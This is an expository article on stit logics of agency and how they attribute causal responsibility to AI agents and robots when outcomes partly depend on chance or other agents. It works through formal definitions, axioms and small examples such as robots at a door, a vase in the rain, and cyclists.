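# Attributing responsibility to AI agents with logics of agency, when events are partly outside their control

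## What does it mean to say that an agent brought something about?

Logics of agency are formal languages for describing who did what. Their characteristic sentences have the form "agent i sees to it that φ", where φ can be any statement, and the logic defines exactly when such a sentence is true. The best-known family is called stit, short for "seeing to it that". Philosophers developed it from the 1980s on, mostly with human agents in mind, and computer scientists have since applied it to programs and robots.

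Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal without step-by-step instruction, the job of keeping a warehouse stocked. The agent orders a hundred drums of solvent, and a supplier's program ships them a day early. That night a water pipe bursts, and a clerk stacks the drums in a corridor to keep them dry. In the morning someone trips over one and breaks a wrist. The company wants to know what its AI agent did. The agent placed the order, but it is less clear whether it also brought about the broken wrist. Without the order there would have been no drums in the corridor, but the order did not make the fall inevitable. The company needs a rule for dividing up what happened between the agent, the other agents and accident, preferably one that gives the same answer whoever applies it.

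"Responsible" can mean several things here. An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if its conduct produced the outcome. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame or praise for the outcome, and legally responsible if the law attaches some consequence to its part in the outcome, such as a duty to pay. An agent can be responsible in one of these senses but not the others. If a delivery robot rounds a corner and knocks over a ladder, it has caused the ladder to fall, but few people would blame it morally, and a court might make the robot's owner pay for the damage even though the owner was elsewhere at the time.

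In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) holds that an agent, which may be a person, a computer program or a robot, is responsible for a state of affairs when its involvement in producing that state warrants blame or praise under a moral or legal system of norms. The most basic component is causal responsibility, which means that the agent is the "material author" of what happened. The agent's knowledge, intentions and duties are further components. Basic stit logic represents only causal responsibility. It has no symbols for knowledge, intention or duty, so its formulas cannot establish guilt. Even causation is represented in a rather limited way, since the formulas describe only what an agent's choice guaranteed and not the mechanism that produced the result.

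### Moments, histories and choices

The logic represents time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and many branches for the future. This idea goes back to a letter Saul Kripke wrote to the logician Arthur Prior in September 1958 (*Branching Time*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). A moment is a snapshot of the whole world at an instant. A history is one complete possible course of events, a single path through the tree from end to end. Many histories can pass through the same moment. They share everything up to that moment, diverge at some point after it, and never rejoin.

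Whether the future is open in this picture does not depend on what anyone knows. If a valve is shut, it is shut on every history through that moment, even if an engineer cannot tell. A moment has exactly one past, so it differs from a program state, which a program can reach by several routes. The picture also assumes instants that span the whole world, which is Newtonian and fits poorly with relativity. Belnap, Perloff and Xu concede this in their 2001 book, the standard treatment of stit, but keep the assumption as a worthwhile approximation, and it is adequate for two robots in one building.

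The theory adds agents and their choices to this tree. A choice is the set of histories that an agent keeps open by acting in a particular way. Each history through a moment belongs to exactly one of the choices available to the agent at that moment. By acting, the agent rules out every history in the choices it did not take, but it usually cannot pick a single history from those that remain. The other agents' choices narrow them further. If several histories still remain, whatever determines which one occurs is called "nature".

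Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, places two conditions on choices. The first is that no agent can choose between histories that have not yet divided. If two histories will separate only tomorrow, when a coin lands, nothing an agent does today can keep one and exclude the other. The second condition, which Belnap called "Something Happens" and later authors call the independence of agents, concerns several agents acting at the same moment. Every combination of their available choices must be possible, meaning that for any selection of one available choice per agent, at least one history belongs to all the selected choices.

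An agent may also have only one available choice, which contains every history. Belnap suspected that most of us are in that position most of the time, and had no doubt that people who are asleep are. The same is true of a robot that is switched off.

This requires only a division of the histories, so an agent need not deliberate or have a mind. Belnap was thinking of people, and set aside "the action of programs and starter motors" as action only in a wide sense. But the formal definitions don't include that restriction, and Ramírez Abarca and others have dropped it.

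### Settled, ensured, brought about

What an agent does at a moment depends on which history unfolds, so a statement is true or false at a pair of a moment m and a history h, written m/h. For example, "The door opens" is true at m/h if the door opens on h. Let H_m be the set of all histories through m, and let Choice_i(h) be the one of agent i's available choices that contains h, which is the choice i makes if h unfolds. The sign ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the point on its left. The three main definitions below follow the truth conditions in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008), with one change of notation.

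A statement φ is settled, written □φ, when it holds on every history through the moment, whatever anyone does:

m/h ⊨ □φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every h′ in H_m.

Agent i ensures φ, written [i]φ, when φ holds on every history compatible with i's actual choice:

m/h ⊨ [i]φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every h′ in Choice_i(h).

Agent i brings about φ, written E_i φ, when i ensures φ and φ was not already settled:

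m/h ⊨ E_i φ if and only if m/h ⊨ [i]φ and m/h ⊨ ¬□φ.

Logicians call the operator for "ensures" the Chellas stit, after Brian Chellas, and the operator for "brings about" the deliberative stit. Either can be defined using the other and □. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) point out in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that an agent ensures φ exactly when it brings φ about or φ is settled: [i]φ ↔ (E_i φ ∨ □φ).

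"Ensures" is strict in that the agent's choice must guarantee the outcome whatever the other agents and nature do. An act that makes harm ninety-nine per cent likely does not ensure the harm. In the warehouse, the order for solvent left open many histories on which nobody tripped, so the AI agent neither ensured the fall nor brought it about. But "ensures" is lax about settled facts. If φ holds on all histories, then it holds on those in any given choice, so every agent ensures φ whatever it does. The extra clause in "brings about" rules out these cases.

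### Two robots and a door

To illustrate the definitions, suppose two robots, a and b, stand at a door. Each has two choices, to push or to wait. Robot a is strong enough to open the door and robot b is too light to make any difference, so the door opens if and only if a pushes. Their choices give four histories: on h1 both push, on h2 only a pushes, on h3 only b pushes, and on h4 both wait.

Robot a's available choices are the sets {h1, h2} (push) and {h3, h4} (wait). Robot b's are {h1, h3} (push) and {h2, h4} (wait). Any choice of a's overlaps with any choice of b's, so the robots are independent. Each overlap contains just one history, which leaves nature nothing to decide. Since the operators concern only what happens at the moment of choice, a single moment is all the model needs, and Lyon and van Berkel (2019), in *Automating Agential Reasoning*, use models of just this one-moment kind.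 With "open" for the statement that the door opens, the verdicts are these:

| History | Robot a | Robot b | Door | □open | [a]open | E_a open | [b]open | E_b open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | pushes | pushes | opens | false | true | true | false | false |
| h2 | pushes | waits | opens | false | true | true | false | false |
| h3 | waits | pushes | stays shut | false | false | false | false | false |
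| h4 | waits | waits | stays shut | false | false | false | false | false |

On h1, the door's opening is not settled, because the door stays shut on two other histories through this moment, h3 and h4. Robot a's actual choice is {h1, h2}, and the door opens on both, so a ensures that it opens. Since the opening was not settled, a also brings it about. Robot b's actual choice on h1 is {h1, h3}. The door stays shut on h3, so b does not ensure that it opens and therefore does not bring it about, even though b pushed and the door opened. Someone reading a log that recorded only "b pushed; door opened" might wrongly conclude that b brought about the opening. The calculation avoids this error by including what else could have happened while b was pushing.

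On h2 the reasoning for a is the same, but b's choice is now {h2, h4}, and the door stays shut on h4. On h3 and h4 every entry is false, because the door stays shut and nobody can ensure what is false. If we ask instead who brings it about that the door stays shut, robot a does on h3 and h4, and robot b does not on any history.

The robots also differ on h3 and h4. Neither opened the door, but a could have. By waiting, a brought it about that it did not bring about the opening, so E_a ¬E_a open is true on both histories. Robot b had no choice on which it opened the door, so its not doing so was settled, and E_b ¬E_b open is false everywhere. Belnap calls what a did refraining, and distinguishes it from merely not doing something.

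Now suppose that a technician unlocked the door an hour earlier. "The door is unlocked" is then settled, because it is true on all four histories. Robots a and b both ensure it on every history, but neither brings it about on any. If ensuring an outcome were enough for responsibility, both would be responsible for the state of the lock, as would every other agent in the model, including the robot whose power is off. None of them is responsible if the test is bringing the outcome about. The technician still may be, since the same definition can apply at the earlier moment, before the key turned, when there were histories on which the door stayed locked. Responsibility for an outcome that is already settled therefore has to be assessed at an earlier moment.

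Because of the extra clause, an agent can bring something about without bringing about everything that logically follows from it. For example, the statement "the door is unlocked and it opens" was not settled, and robot a ensures it on h1, so a brings it about. But a does not bring it about that the door is unlocked, because that was already settled. Belnap thinks this is the right result, because if I see to it that an injured man is bandaged, I have not thereby seen to it that anyone is injured.

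Chellas (1992), in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, objects that the example depends on a bad translation. The sentence means that there is an injured man and I see to it that *he* is bandaged, and it does not follow that I saw to his injury, whichever operator is used. Ordinary conjunctions also seem to support the inference from seeing to a conjunction to seeing to each part of it. If I see to it that Alphonse is in Alabama and Betty buys a brick, then surely I see to it that Betty buys a brick. Chellas would even accept, as a "trivial pursuit", that whoever sees to anything thereby sees to it that 0 = 0.

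Chellas has a point about the English phrase, but it matters less for attributing outcomes. Chellas too found it hard to believe that agents are accountable for whatever must be so, and suggested leaving "sees to it that" alone and separately studying the conjunction "sees to it that φ, and φ is not settled", which has the same form as E_i φ. With both operators, one can use "ensures" to reason about consequences and "brings about" to list who did what. The loss is also limited. An agent that brings about a conjunction may not bring about every part, but it always brings about at least one, because it ensures both and they cannot both have been settled. In the example, that part is the opening of the door.

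### Xu's axioms

The logician Ming Xu found a short list of axioms from which all the general truths about "settled" and "ensures" for individual agents follow. The axioms also use the symbol ◇φ, short for ¬□¬φ, which means that φ is possible, or in other words that φ holds on at least one history through the moment.

"Settled" obeys the axioms of S5, a standard logic of necessity. The characteristic ones are:

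□(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)

□φ → φ

◇φ → □◇φ

If an implication and its premise are both settled, so is its conclusion. Whatever is settled is true. If something is possible at a moment, it is possible whichever history unfolds, because every history through that moment has the same set of alternatives.

"Ensures" obeys the same axioms, separately for each agent:

[i](φ → ψ) → ([i]φ → [i]ψ)

[i]φ → φ

¬[i]φ → [i]¬[i]φ

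An agent that ensures an implication and its premise also ensures the conclusion. Whatever an agent ensures is the case, so two agents can never ensure contradictory things on the same history. The last formula looks odder, since it means that an agent that does not ensure φ ensures that it does not ensure φ. It holds because all the histories within one choice agree about what the agent ensures by that choice. Refraining therefore needs the stronger operator. Robot b ensures that it does not ensure the door's opening, but only in the weak sense in which it ensures that the door is unlocked.

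A single axiom links the two notions:

□φ → [i]φ

Every agent ensures whatever is settled. Here the laxity of "ensures" appears openly, as a law.

The remaining axiom expresses independence. For two agents it runs:

(◇[a]φ ∧ ◇[b]ψ) → ◇([a]φ ∧ [b]ψ)

If it is possible for a to ensure φ, and possible for b to ensure ψ, then it is possible for them to do so together. Robot a can ensure that the door opens, b can ensure that b waits, and on h2 they do both. The same principle applies to any number of agents. The axiom limits how we can model agents that compete. If b were strong enough to ensure that the door stayed shut against a's push, then a could not also have a choice that ensured its opening, because it would have to be possible for them to make both choices at once, and the door cannot be both open and shut. We must then model a's push as ensuring only that the door opens unless b holds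 it shut.

Xu's system adds the usual propositional logic and two rules of inference, which let us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and □φ from any theorem φ. Xu proved the system complete, meaning that a formula is derivable in it exactly when it is true at every moment and history of every model of the kind described above. We can therefore settle whether a general principle about "ensures" holds by finding a proof or a counterexample.

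Balbiani and colleagues show that with two or more agents, □φ is equivalent to [b][a]φ, so b ensures that a ensures φ only when φ is settled anyway. In the door example, b's choice to push still contains a history on which a pushes and another on which a waits, because independence guarantees that b's act leaves all of a's options open. So b cannot ensure that a ensures the opening. Chellas thought it bizarre that one agent could never see to it that another sees to something, and suspected that independence was at fault. Broersen, in *Agents necessitating effects in Newtonian time and space*, writes that conceptual problems plague the principle.

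### Where the operators came from

Belnap traces the idea back to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed "doing" as bringing it about that something is, or is not, the case. Modern interest came largely from the study of law and obligation, where scholars want to state what a person must see to. According to Belnap, the earliest account with an explicit semantics is in Chellas's *The Logical Form of Imperatives* (1969). There an agent sees to it that φ when φ holds in every alternative that is under the agent's control or responsive to its actions. Belnap objected that nobody in this tradition had explained what this relation between alternatives was. The operator now named after Chellas replaces the relation with the division of histories into choices, and adds the principle of independence.

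Perloff (1991), in *Stit and the language of agency*, credits the stit sentence to a 1988 paper by Belnap and Perloff. In their version, an agent sees to it that φ, at the moment when φ holds, if some earlier choice of the agent's guaranteed that φ would hold by then, and φ might otherwise have failed. Belnap later named this the achievement stit. This backward-looking definition matches the way people ask about harm after the event, but the gap in time between choice and result causes problems. Chellas constructed a case in which an agent now sees to it that something was so in the past, although the agent did not see to it at any time in the past.

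The deliberative stit closes the gap by evaluating the agent's action at the moment of choice. Franz von Kutschera gave its semantics in 1986, and John Horty later proposed it in discussion with Belnap. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, developed it in detail and applied it to omission, ability and obligation. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, then built a theory of duty on the logic of agency. Its central claim is that what an agent ought to do is not the same as what ought to be the case about the agent's doings. Horty determines what an agent ought to do by analogy with decision theory, treating an agent who acts among open histories like one who chooses under uncertainty.

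## How does the logic separate an agent's doing from what merely happens?

In the example of the two robots at the door, their choices together determined everything that happened. Usually, some events don't depend on the agents' choices. For example, after a drone leaves a parcel on a doorstep, it may rain or stay dry whatever the drone does. To attribute outcomes in such cases, the logic has to distinguish the branches an agent chooses between from the branches that simply occur.

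Computer scientists face the same problem. They often describe a system as a set of states with arrows, called transitions, leading from one state to the next. Where several arrows leave a state, the diagram does not show why. *Connecting Logics of Choice and Change* (van Benthem and Pacuit, 2012) points out that people sometimes read such a fork as somebody's choice and sometimes as unpredictable variation. Suppose that two arrows leave a state, one for event e and one for event f. An agent decides which event occurs if each arrow belongs to a separate choice, but not if both belong to the same choice. The arrows are the same in both cases, and only their grouping into the agent's choices differs. Van Benthem and Pacuit use this grouping to represent what they call "control".

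### Transitions with agents in them

In *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (2008), Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, built a logic of agency on such diagrams. A transition in this logic is one step of the whole system, from an initial state to a resulting state. It includes what every agent does, what the environment does, and events that nobody performs, such as a vase falling. We can picture it as labelled with a list (a₁, …, aₙ, a_env), containing one entry for each agent and one for the environment. Sergot calls agent i's entry its "strand" of the transition.

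Write τ ∼ τ′ when two transitions start from the same state, and τ ∼ᵢ τ′ when, in addition, agent i acts the same way in both. The definitions are then:

τ ⊨ □φ if and only if τ′ ⊨ φ for every τ′ with τ ∼ τ′.

τ ⊨ [i]φ if and only if τ′ ⊨ φ for every τ′ with τ ∼ᵢ τ′.

These are the earlier definitions of "settled" and "ensures", with the initial state in place of the moment and the transition in place of the history. Each of i's choices consists of all the transitions in which i acts the same way. The formula 0:F means that F holds in the initial state of a transition, and 1:F means that F holds in the resulting state. Formulas can also describe the transition itself, which is sometimes necessary because different events can have the same initial and resulting states. For example, these states may be the same whether a vase falls from a table to the floor or somebody lifts it down.

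Sergot defines "agent i brings about φ" by two conditions. The first is that φ holds on every transition from the same state on which i acts as it actually did. The second is that φ might have been false if i had acted differently, which means that there is at least one transition from the same state on which i acts differently and φ is false. This definition is equivalent to the earlier E_i φ, which required only that φ was not settled in place of the second condition. If φ is false on some transition from this state, the first condition implies that i acts differently on that transition.

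The derivation also shows that the clause "not already settled" adds a comparison between what the agent did and what might have happened had it done something else. The comparison is weak because it requires only that the outcome was avoidable under some alternative, not that it would have failed to occur under all of them.

Unlike stit, Sergot's logic does not require agents to be independent. Some combinations of acts are impossible, since two agents cannot carry the same vase in opposite directions at once. Sergot (2014), in *Some Examples Formulated in a 'Seeing to It That' Logic*, reports finding no convincing justification for assuming independence. Without independence, one agent can bring it about that another agent brings something about, which the stit axioms rule out.

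The word "unwitting" in the title of the 2008 report means both inadvertent and unaware. As in stit, an agent need not have a mind. The definitions require only that, for any two transitions from the same state, we can say whether the agent did the same thing in both. We can say this of a person, a planning program or a thermostat, which either switches the heating on or leaves it off. An agent can therefore bring about the breaking of a vase that it cannot detect. Sergot defines agency this broadly for two reasons. He wants to find out what we can say about agency before adding intention, communication and other features one at a time. He also has a practical reason, which is that many systems consist of simple components that do not reason at all.

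### The vase and the rain

Sergot's simplest example has one agent, a, which can leave a vase indoors or put it outside. Let a be a robot. It may or may not be raining when the step is over, and the robot has no influence on that. (Sergot also makes it forbidden for the vase to be out in the rain, but the attribution does not depend on this.) At the start the vase is indoors and the weather is dry, so four transitions are possible:

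| Transition | Robot's act | Weather afterwards | E_a 1:out | E_a 1:rain | E_a 1:(out ∧ rain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | leaves the vase in | dry | false | false | false |
| t2 | leaves the vase in | rain | false | false | false |
| t3 | puts the vase out | dry | true | false | false |
| t4 | puts the vase out | rain | true | false | false |

The robot's choices are {t1, t2} and {t3, t4}. Suppose t4 happens, so the vase ends up outside in the rain.

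The robot brought it about that the vase is outside. Its actual choice is {t3, t4}, and the vase is outside at the end of both, so the robot ensures this. The outcome was also not settled, because the vase is indoors at the end of t1.

The robot did not bring about the rain, because its choice did not ensure rain. That choice includes t3, and it is dry at the end of t3.

The vase's being outside in the rain fails the same test, because on t3 the vase is outside but dry. The robot brought it about that the vase is outside, but not that it is outside in the rain. The test counts only what the act guaranteed, which may seem too lenient, since anyone who puts a vase outdoors takes a chance with the weather.

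The requirement that the act guarantee the outcome prevents the robot from being held responsible for the weather. A weaker test would hold the robot responsible for whatever is true and might have been false had it acted differently. On t4, the robot would then be responsible for the vase's being outside in the rain, as we may want, but also for the rain itself, because the weather might have been dry had the robot left the vase indoors (t1). Sergot rejects the weaker test for that reason.

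This analysis depends on the judgement that the robot does the same thing in t3 and t4. Sergot has in mind a simple movement, such as a single push. If moving the vase is instead a long process of packing and carrying, the robot might act differently when rain starts halfway, for example by throwing a sheet over the vase. If we describe that whole process as one transition, the robot's acts in t3 and t4 differ, and {t4} becomes a choice of its own. The robot would then ensure in t4 that it rains, and since rain was not settled, the formula would imply that the robot brings about the rain. This is a mistake because it treats the robot's reaction to the weather as a choice of weather. We can correct it by dividing the process into two transitions, with the rain starting in the first and the robot responding in the second.

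### Two agents with a hand in the same outcome

An agent's doing also has to be separated from what other agents do, and "brings about" does this less sharply than it separates an agent's doing from the weather. Sergot imagines two blind robots pushing against the same spring-loaded door, each strong enough to keep it shut and neither able to detect the other. The door might spring open if neither pushed, so it is not settled that the door stays shut. When both push, each robot's push guarantees that the door stays shut, so each robot brings this about.

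Sergot therefore defines a stronger operator for sole agency, written E⁺. Agent i alone brings about φ when i ensures φ and φ could have failed even if all the other agents had acted as they did. A robot alone keeps the door shut if only it pushes, but not if both robots push, because the other's push would then have been enough. If one agent alone brings something about, no other agent brings it about in either sense. In a model with only one agent, such as the vase model, the two operators are equivalent.

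### Where to put the rain

In the vase model, the robot's choice leaves open whether it rains, and nothing in the model produces the rain. This is the simplest way to represent uncontrolled events, since we can conclude that the robot did not cause the rain without a theory of the weather. The drawback is that the model groups all uncontrolled events together without distinguishing among them.

Alternatively, we can treat nature as an extra agent, n, whose choices are dry weather {t1, t3} and rain {t2, t4}. Each choice of the robot's now overlaps with each choice of nature's in exactly one transition, so their choices together determine what happens. Van Benthem and Pacuit describe a model of this kind as one with enough agents, perhaps including the "environment", to determine every outcome. The values in the table stay the same because they depend only on the robot's choices, which have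 not changed. But on t4 we can now add that nature brings about the rain, and that the robot and nature together ensure that the vase is outside in the rain. The model now attributes every fact to one or more agents, although it would be absurd to blame nature.

However, adding nature as an agent can change whether the robot counts as the sole author of an outcome. Suppose that a café closes its terrace whenever it rains or the vase is standing there. On t4 the robot brings about the closure, and in the original model it is the sole author because there is no other agent. Once nature counts as an agent, the robot is no longer the sole author, because nature's rain would have closed the terrace anyway. Adding nature therefore changes the value of E⁺_a but not that of E_a. Anyone using E⁺_a, the stronger operator, first has to decide whether accidents count as another agent's acts.

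In a stit model, nature must also be independent of the other agents, and this can require extra histories. Suppose we record the weather only when the vase is outside. There are then three transitions, and the robot's choice to leave the vase indoors contains just one of them. Van Benthem and Pacuit observe that in such a case a second agent can have only one choice. Each of its choices would have to include the robot's single transition, and two different choices cannot share a transition. To give nature, the second agent here, more than one choice, we must split the indoor transition into a rainy one and a dry one, even though the weather does not affect the vase indoors.

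A choice model is deterministic if the choices of all the agents together always leave exactly one outcome. In *Doing without nature* (2017), Van De Putte, Tamminga and Duijf prove that every indeterministic choice model can be turned into a deterministic one with the same number of agents, of which the original is a "bounded morphic image". This generalises a result by van Benthem and Pacuit for finite models with two players. It also strengthens the link with game theory, because a deterministic choice model corresponds to a normal game form, a table that assigns one outcome to each combination of the players' options.

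A bounded morphism is a map from one model to another that preserves the basic facts and the structure of choice. Here it maps each history of the deterministic model to a history of the original, and every original history is the image of one or more histories. If two histories lie in the same choice of some agent, so do their images. Conversely, if the image of a history h shares an agent's choice with an original history h′, then h shares that agent's choice with some history that maps to h′. So any formula built from basic facts, □ and the operators [i] for individual agents has the same truth value at a history and at its image. This includes formulas with E_i, which is defined from these.

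A small construction shows how the rain can lose its independence without any change in these verdicts. Add to the vase model a second robot, b, which is standing idle and has a single choice. Now split that choice into two versions, 1 and 2, and do the same to each of robot a's choices. Let it rain exactly when the two version numbers differ:

| | b idles, version 1 | b idles, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
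| a leaves the vase in, version 1 | in, dry | in, rain |
| a leaves the vase in, version 2 | in, rain | in, dry |
| a puts the vase out, version 1 | out, dry | out, rain |
| a puts the vase out, version 2 | out, rain | out, dry |

Each cell holds one outcome, so the model is deterministic. Each row still contains both kinds of weather, so a cannot ensure rain. Each column contains all four of the original outcomes, so b can ensure only what was already settled. The verdicts about each robot individually are the same as before. The construction needs the second robot because, in a deterministic model with only one agent, each choice contains a single history, and the agent ensures everything that happens.

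Nature can therefore be left out when attributing responsibility to individuals. Formulas about what single agents ensure or bring about cannot distinguish an open outcome that is due to chance from one that depends on how several agents' acts combine. This does not mean that there is no chance, or that the two robots are responsible for the weather. The version numbers are a mathematical device, and the theorem does not imply that real agents have such options or could use them.

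The equivalence also fails when we consider both robots together. In the second table, their two choices determine a single cell, so together they ensure rain whenever it rains. In the original model, they do not ensure rain, because their choices together leave the weather open. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) notes that Horty's logic of group agency allows a joint action of all the agents to leave more than one outcome possible. To avoid attributing accidents to a group, we have to preserve that openness or name nature as a separate agent and leave it out of the group.

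### Doing and being able

An agent that did not do something may still have been able to. The usual formula for "agent i is able to ensure φ" is ◇[i]φ, which means that i ensures φ on at least one history through the moment. In the vase model, ◇[a]1:out is true on all four transitions, including those on which the robot leaves the vase indoors, because ability depends on the initial state and not on which transition occurs. Sergot's notation makes this explicit by treating "i can ensure φ" as a formula about states and "i ensures φ" as a formula about transitions.

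Ability also requires more than possibility. It is possible for the vase to end up outside in the rain, as it does on t4, but the robot is not able to ensure this because neither of its choices guarantees rain. It is able to ensure that this does not happen, by leaving the vase indoors.

In t3, the robot puts the vase out and the weather happens to stay dry. The vase escapes the rain, and the robot was able to ensure that it would. But the robot did not bring this about, because its actual choice also contained t4. Showing that an agent was able to secure a good result, and that the result occurred, is therefore not enough to show that the agent secured it.

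Like "ensures", the formula ◇[i]φ is true whenever φ is already a settled fact. To express an ability to make a difference, we can use ◇E_i φ, which is true when i has a choice that guarantees φ and φ is not already settled.

A similar notion appears in Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020 to describe an agent and its environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. A set of worlds is ensurable if the agent has an option that leads into the set whatever the environment does. It is preventable if the agent has an option that leads outside the set whatever the environment does, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. If the agent's options are the robot's two acts and the environment's options are the weather, then "the vase is outside"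 is controllable, "the vase is outside in the rain" is preventable but not ensurable, and "it rains" is neither ensurable nor preventable.

"Ensurable" thus corresponds to ◇[i]φ, where the environment includes everything other than the agent, including any other agents. A Cartesian frame has no counterpart to [i]φ unless we add a record of which option the agent took. Knowing which world resulted may not be enough to identify that option, because two options can lead to the same world. In a stit model, each history belongs to exactly one of the agent's choices, so we can tell from the history what the agent did.

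## Does the verdict change when the same situation is modelled differently?

The company with the solvent wanted a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it. The definitions do this once everyone agrees on a model, but two people can model the same events differently. In 2014 Sergot worked through several small examples and found that the verdict on who brought something about often depended on which model was used, even when both looked reasonable. He could find no general principle for choosing between them.

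### A cyclist that always swerves left

Two cyclists, a and b, ride towards each other on a path. Each can swerve to its own left or right. If both go left or both go right they pass safely, and otherwise they crash. The four possible transitions are ll, lr, rl and rr, where the first letter gives a's direction and the second gives b's.

Suppose rl happens. Cyclist a's choice is {rl, rr}, and there is no crash on rr, so a did not bring about the crash. Cyclist b's choice is {ll, rl}, and there is no crash on ll, so b did not either. Only the two choices together ensure it. (Sergot also puts a under an obligation to avoid the crash, which makes no difference here.)

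Now suppose that b always swerves left in this situation, from reflex or because of its program. If we model only what can happen, we drop the transitions lr and rr. Cyclist a's choices are then {ll} and {rl}, while b has a single choice that contains both transitions. On rl, a ensures the crash, and the crash was avoidable because it doesn't happen on ll, so a brings it about. Cyclist b brings about nothing, since an agent with one choice ensures only what is settled. So a alone is responsible, even though a may not have known what b would do.

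Alternatively, we can keep all four transitions and add a formula prog_b, which is true wherever b follows its program. Cyclist b can now depart from the program, although it never does. The choices on rl are the original ones, so neither cyclist brings about the crash.

Sergot calls these the "actual" and the "explicit protocol" models and thinks both are defensible. If b were a gate worked by a sensor, we would readily count its behaviour as part of a's surroundings. That is harder to accept if b deliberates about other matters and responds only to oncoming bicycles by reflex. He looked for a formula in the larger model that would match a's responsibility in the smaller one, and reported that the two obvious candidates failed.

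A conditional does work, provided we evaluate it only where b follows its program. On rl, a brings it about that *if* b follows its program there is a crash:

E_a(prog_b → crash)

The conditional is true on both transitions in a's choice, on rl because there is a crash and on rr because b departs from the program. It is false on ll, so it is not settled. More generally, if φ contains no agency operators, E_a φ holds in the actual model exactly where E_a(prog_b → φ) holds on the corresponding transition of the larger one, because deleting a transition has the same effect as making the conditional trivially true there.

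So the two models are consistent, because the verdict against a in the smaller model is a conditional verdict with the condition left out. But the same method also works against b. On rl, b brings it about that if a swerves right there is a crash, so anyone who holds a's conduct fixed can attribute the crash to b. The formula shows that the two sides disagree about whose conduct to hold fixed, but it does not settle the disagreement.

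AI researchers often hold the conduct of some agents fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a formal account of learning among several agents, points out that fixing some agents' policies leaves an environment with fewer agents. This is harmless if we only want to predict what will happen, but if we want to attribute responsibility for the result, it rules out the fixed agents before we start.

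### A cyclist that reacts

In the next case, b copies a, swerving whichever way a does. If we treat the whole encounter as one step, only ll and rr are possible, and each cyclist's choices are {ll} and {rr}. On ll, b brings it about that b swerves left. Since a's choice contains only ll, a brings it about that b brings this about.

That does not show that a has any special power over b, because the model is symmetrical. On ll, it is equally true that b brings it about that a brings it about that a swerves left. The model does not represent which cyclist is reacting to which. Neither cyclist gets credit for avoiding a crash, because "no crash" holds on both transitions and is therefore settled.

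The encounter can also be modelled in two steps, where cyclist a swerves in the first and cyclist b responds in the second. Once a has gone left, the only available transition is the one in which b also goes left. Cyclist b's swerve is already settled, so b does not bring it about. In the first step, a brings it about that b will swerve left, but not that b will bring about that swerve.

Sergot gives a short proof that the nested claim must fail here. If a could lead b into a state from which b brings about φ on every transition, then φ would be true on every transition from that state. φ would then be settled there, so b could not bring it about on any of those transitions. One agent can put another in a position where an outcome is inevitable, or where the other has a choice, but not in a position where the other is bound to bring the outcome about.

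Sergot sees no reason always to prefer a more detailed model, so the two-step model isn't necessarily the correct one just because reactions take time. Sergot also doubts that a most detailed model exists, since we can divide any step again if we look more closely.

The verdict also depends on which of b's movements we count as the same act. If we return to a single step but let b sometimes fail to copy a, all four transitions are possible and a crash occurs exactly when b fails. Sergot concludes that b still does not bring about the crash. If b's options are left and right, this follows as before, because its choice {ll, rl} contains a safe transition. But we could also describe b's options as copying a, {ll, rr}, and doing the opposite, {lr, rl}. On that description, b brings about every crash.

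### A narrow doorway

Agents a and b are both in the left of two rooms, and the doorway between the rooms is too narrow for both to go through at once. The simplest model has three transitions: neither agent moves, only a moves, or only b moves. If a moves, a's choice contains only that transition, so a brings it about that b stays in the room. Agent b's choice contains the two transitions in which b does not move, so b also brings this about.

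Sergot then adds an explanation of why both cannot pass. Each agent can try to go through or not. If both try, either they get stuck or a, who is slightly stronger or faster, gets through. Agent b never gets through ahead of a. The verdicts on b's staying in the room are now these:

| What happens | a brings it about that b stays | b brings it about that b stays |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tries | false | true |
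| Only a tries, and gets through | true | true |
| Only b tries, and gets through | false | false |
| Both try and get stuck | true | false |
| Both try, and a gets through | true | false |

In the simple model, if a moves and b stays, both agents are responsible for b's staying. In the detailed model, both are responsible only if b did not try to move. The verdict changes more when neither agent moves. In the simple model b alone is then responsible, but in the detailed model a alone is responsible if the two got stuck. The simple model gives the wrong verdict because it represents a failed attempt to move and standing still as the same act.

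### The dispute over independence

The agents are not independent in the simple doorway model, because either can move but not both. They become independent in the detailed model, where every combination of trying and not trying is possible. Defenders of the independence condition may therefore argue that when it fails, we have described what the agents achieved rather than what they did.

Sergot is unpersuaded by the independence assumption, which requires every combination of the agents' choices to be possible, and complains that stit authors adopt it without question. It excludes every model in which one agent's act takes away another's option in the same step, including the one-step model of the cyclist that copies. Some say that we need the assumption to guarantee that the agents' choices fit together, but Sergot points out that even without it at least one combination is always possible,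 namely the one that occurs.

In their 2001 book, Belnap, Perloff and Xu defend the condition by arguing that neither of two simultaneous choices comes before the other in the causal order. If one could still limit the other, the theory of agency would contain something as exotic as the linked behaviour of distant particles in quantum mechanics. On this view, an agent can constrain another only by acting earlier, as the leading cyclist does. People who build causal models follow a similar rule for practical reasons. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how to identify agents by experiment, advises choosing logically independent variables, so that no value of one excludes a value of another.

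The defence is convincing where we can separate an attempt from its result. For example, two programs can both request exclusive use of a file, though only one can get it, so it is sensible to treat sending the request as the choice. But the argument concerns instants, whereas a step in a transition model takes time, and agents can interfere with each other during it. Sergot also warns that adding detail does not always restore independence. The condition is more useful as a check on a model than as a law about agents. Even as a check, it does not help with the cyclist that always swerves left, because both models of that encounter satisfy it.

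### Trained policies

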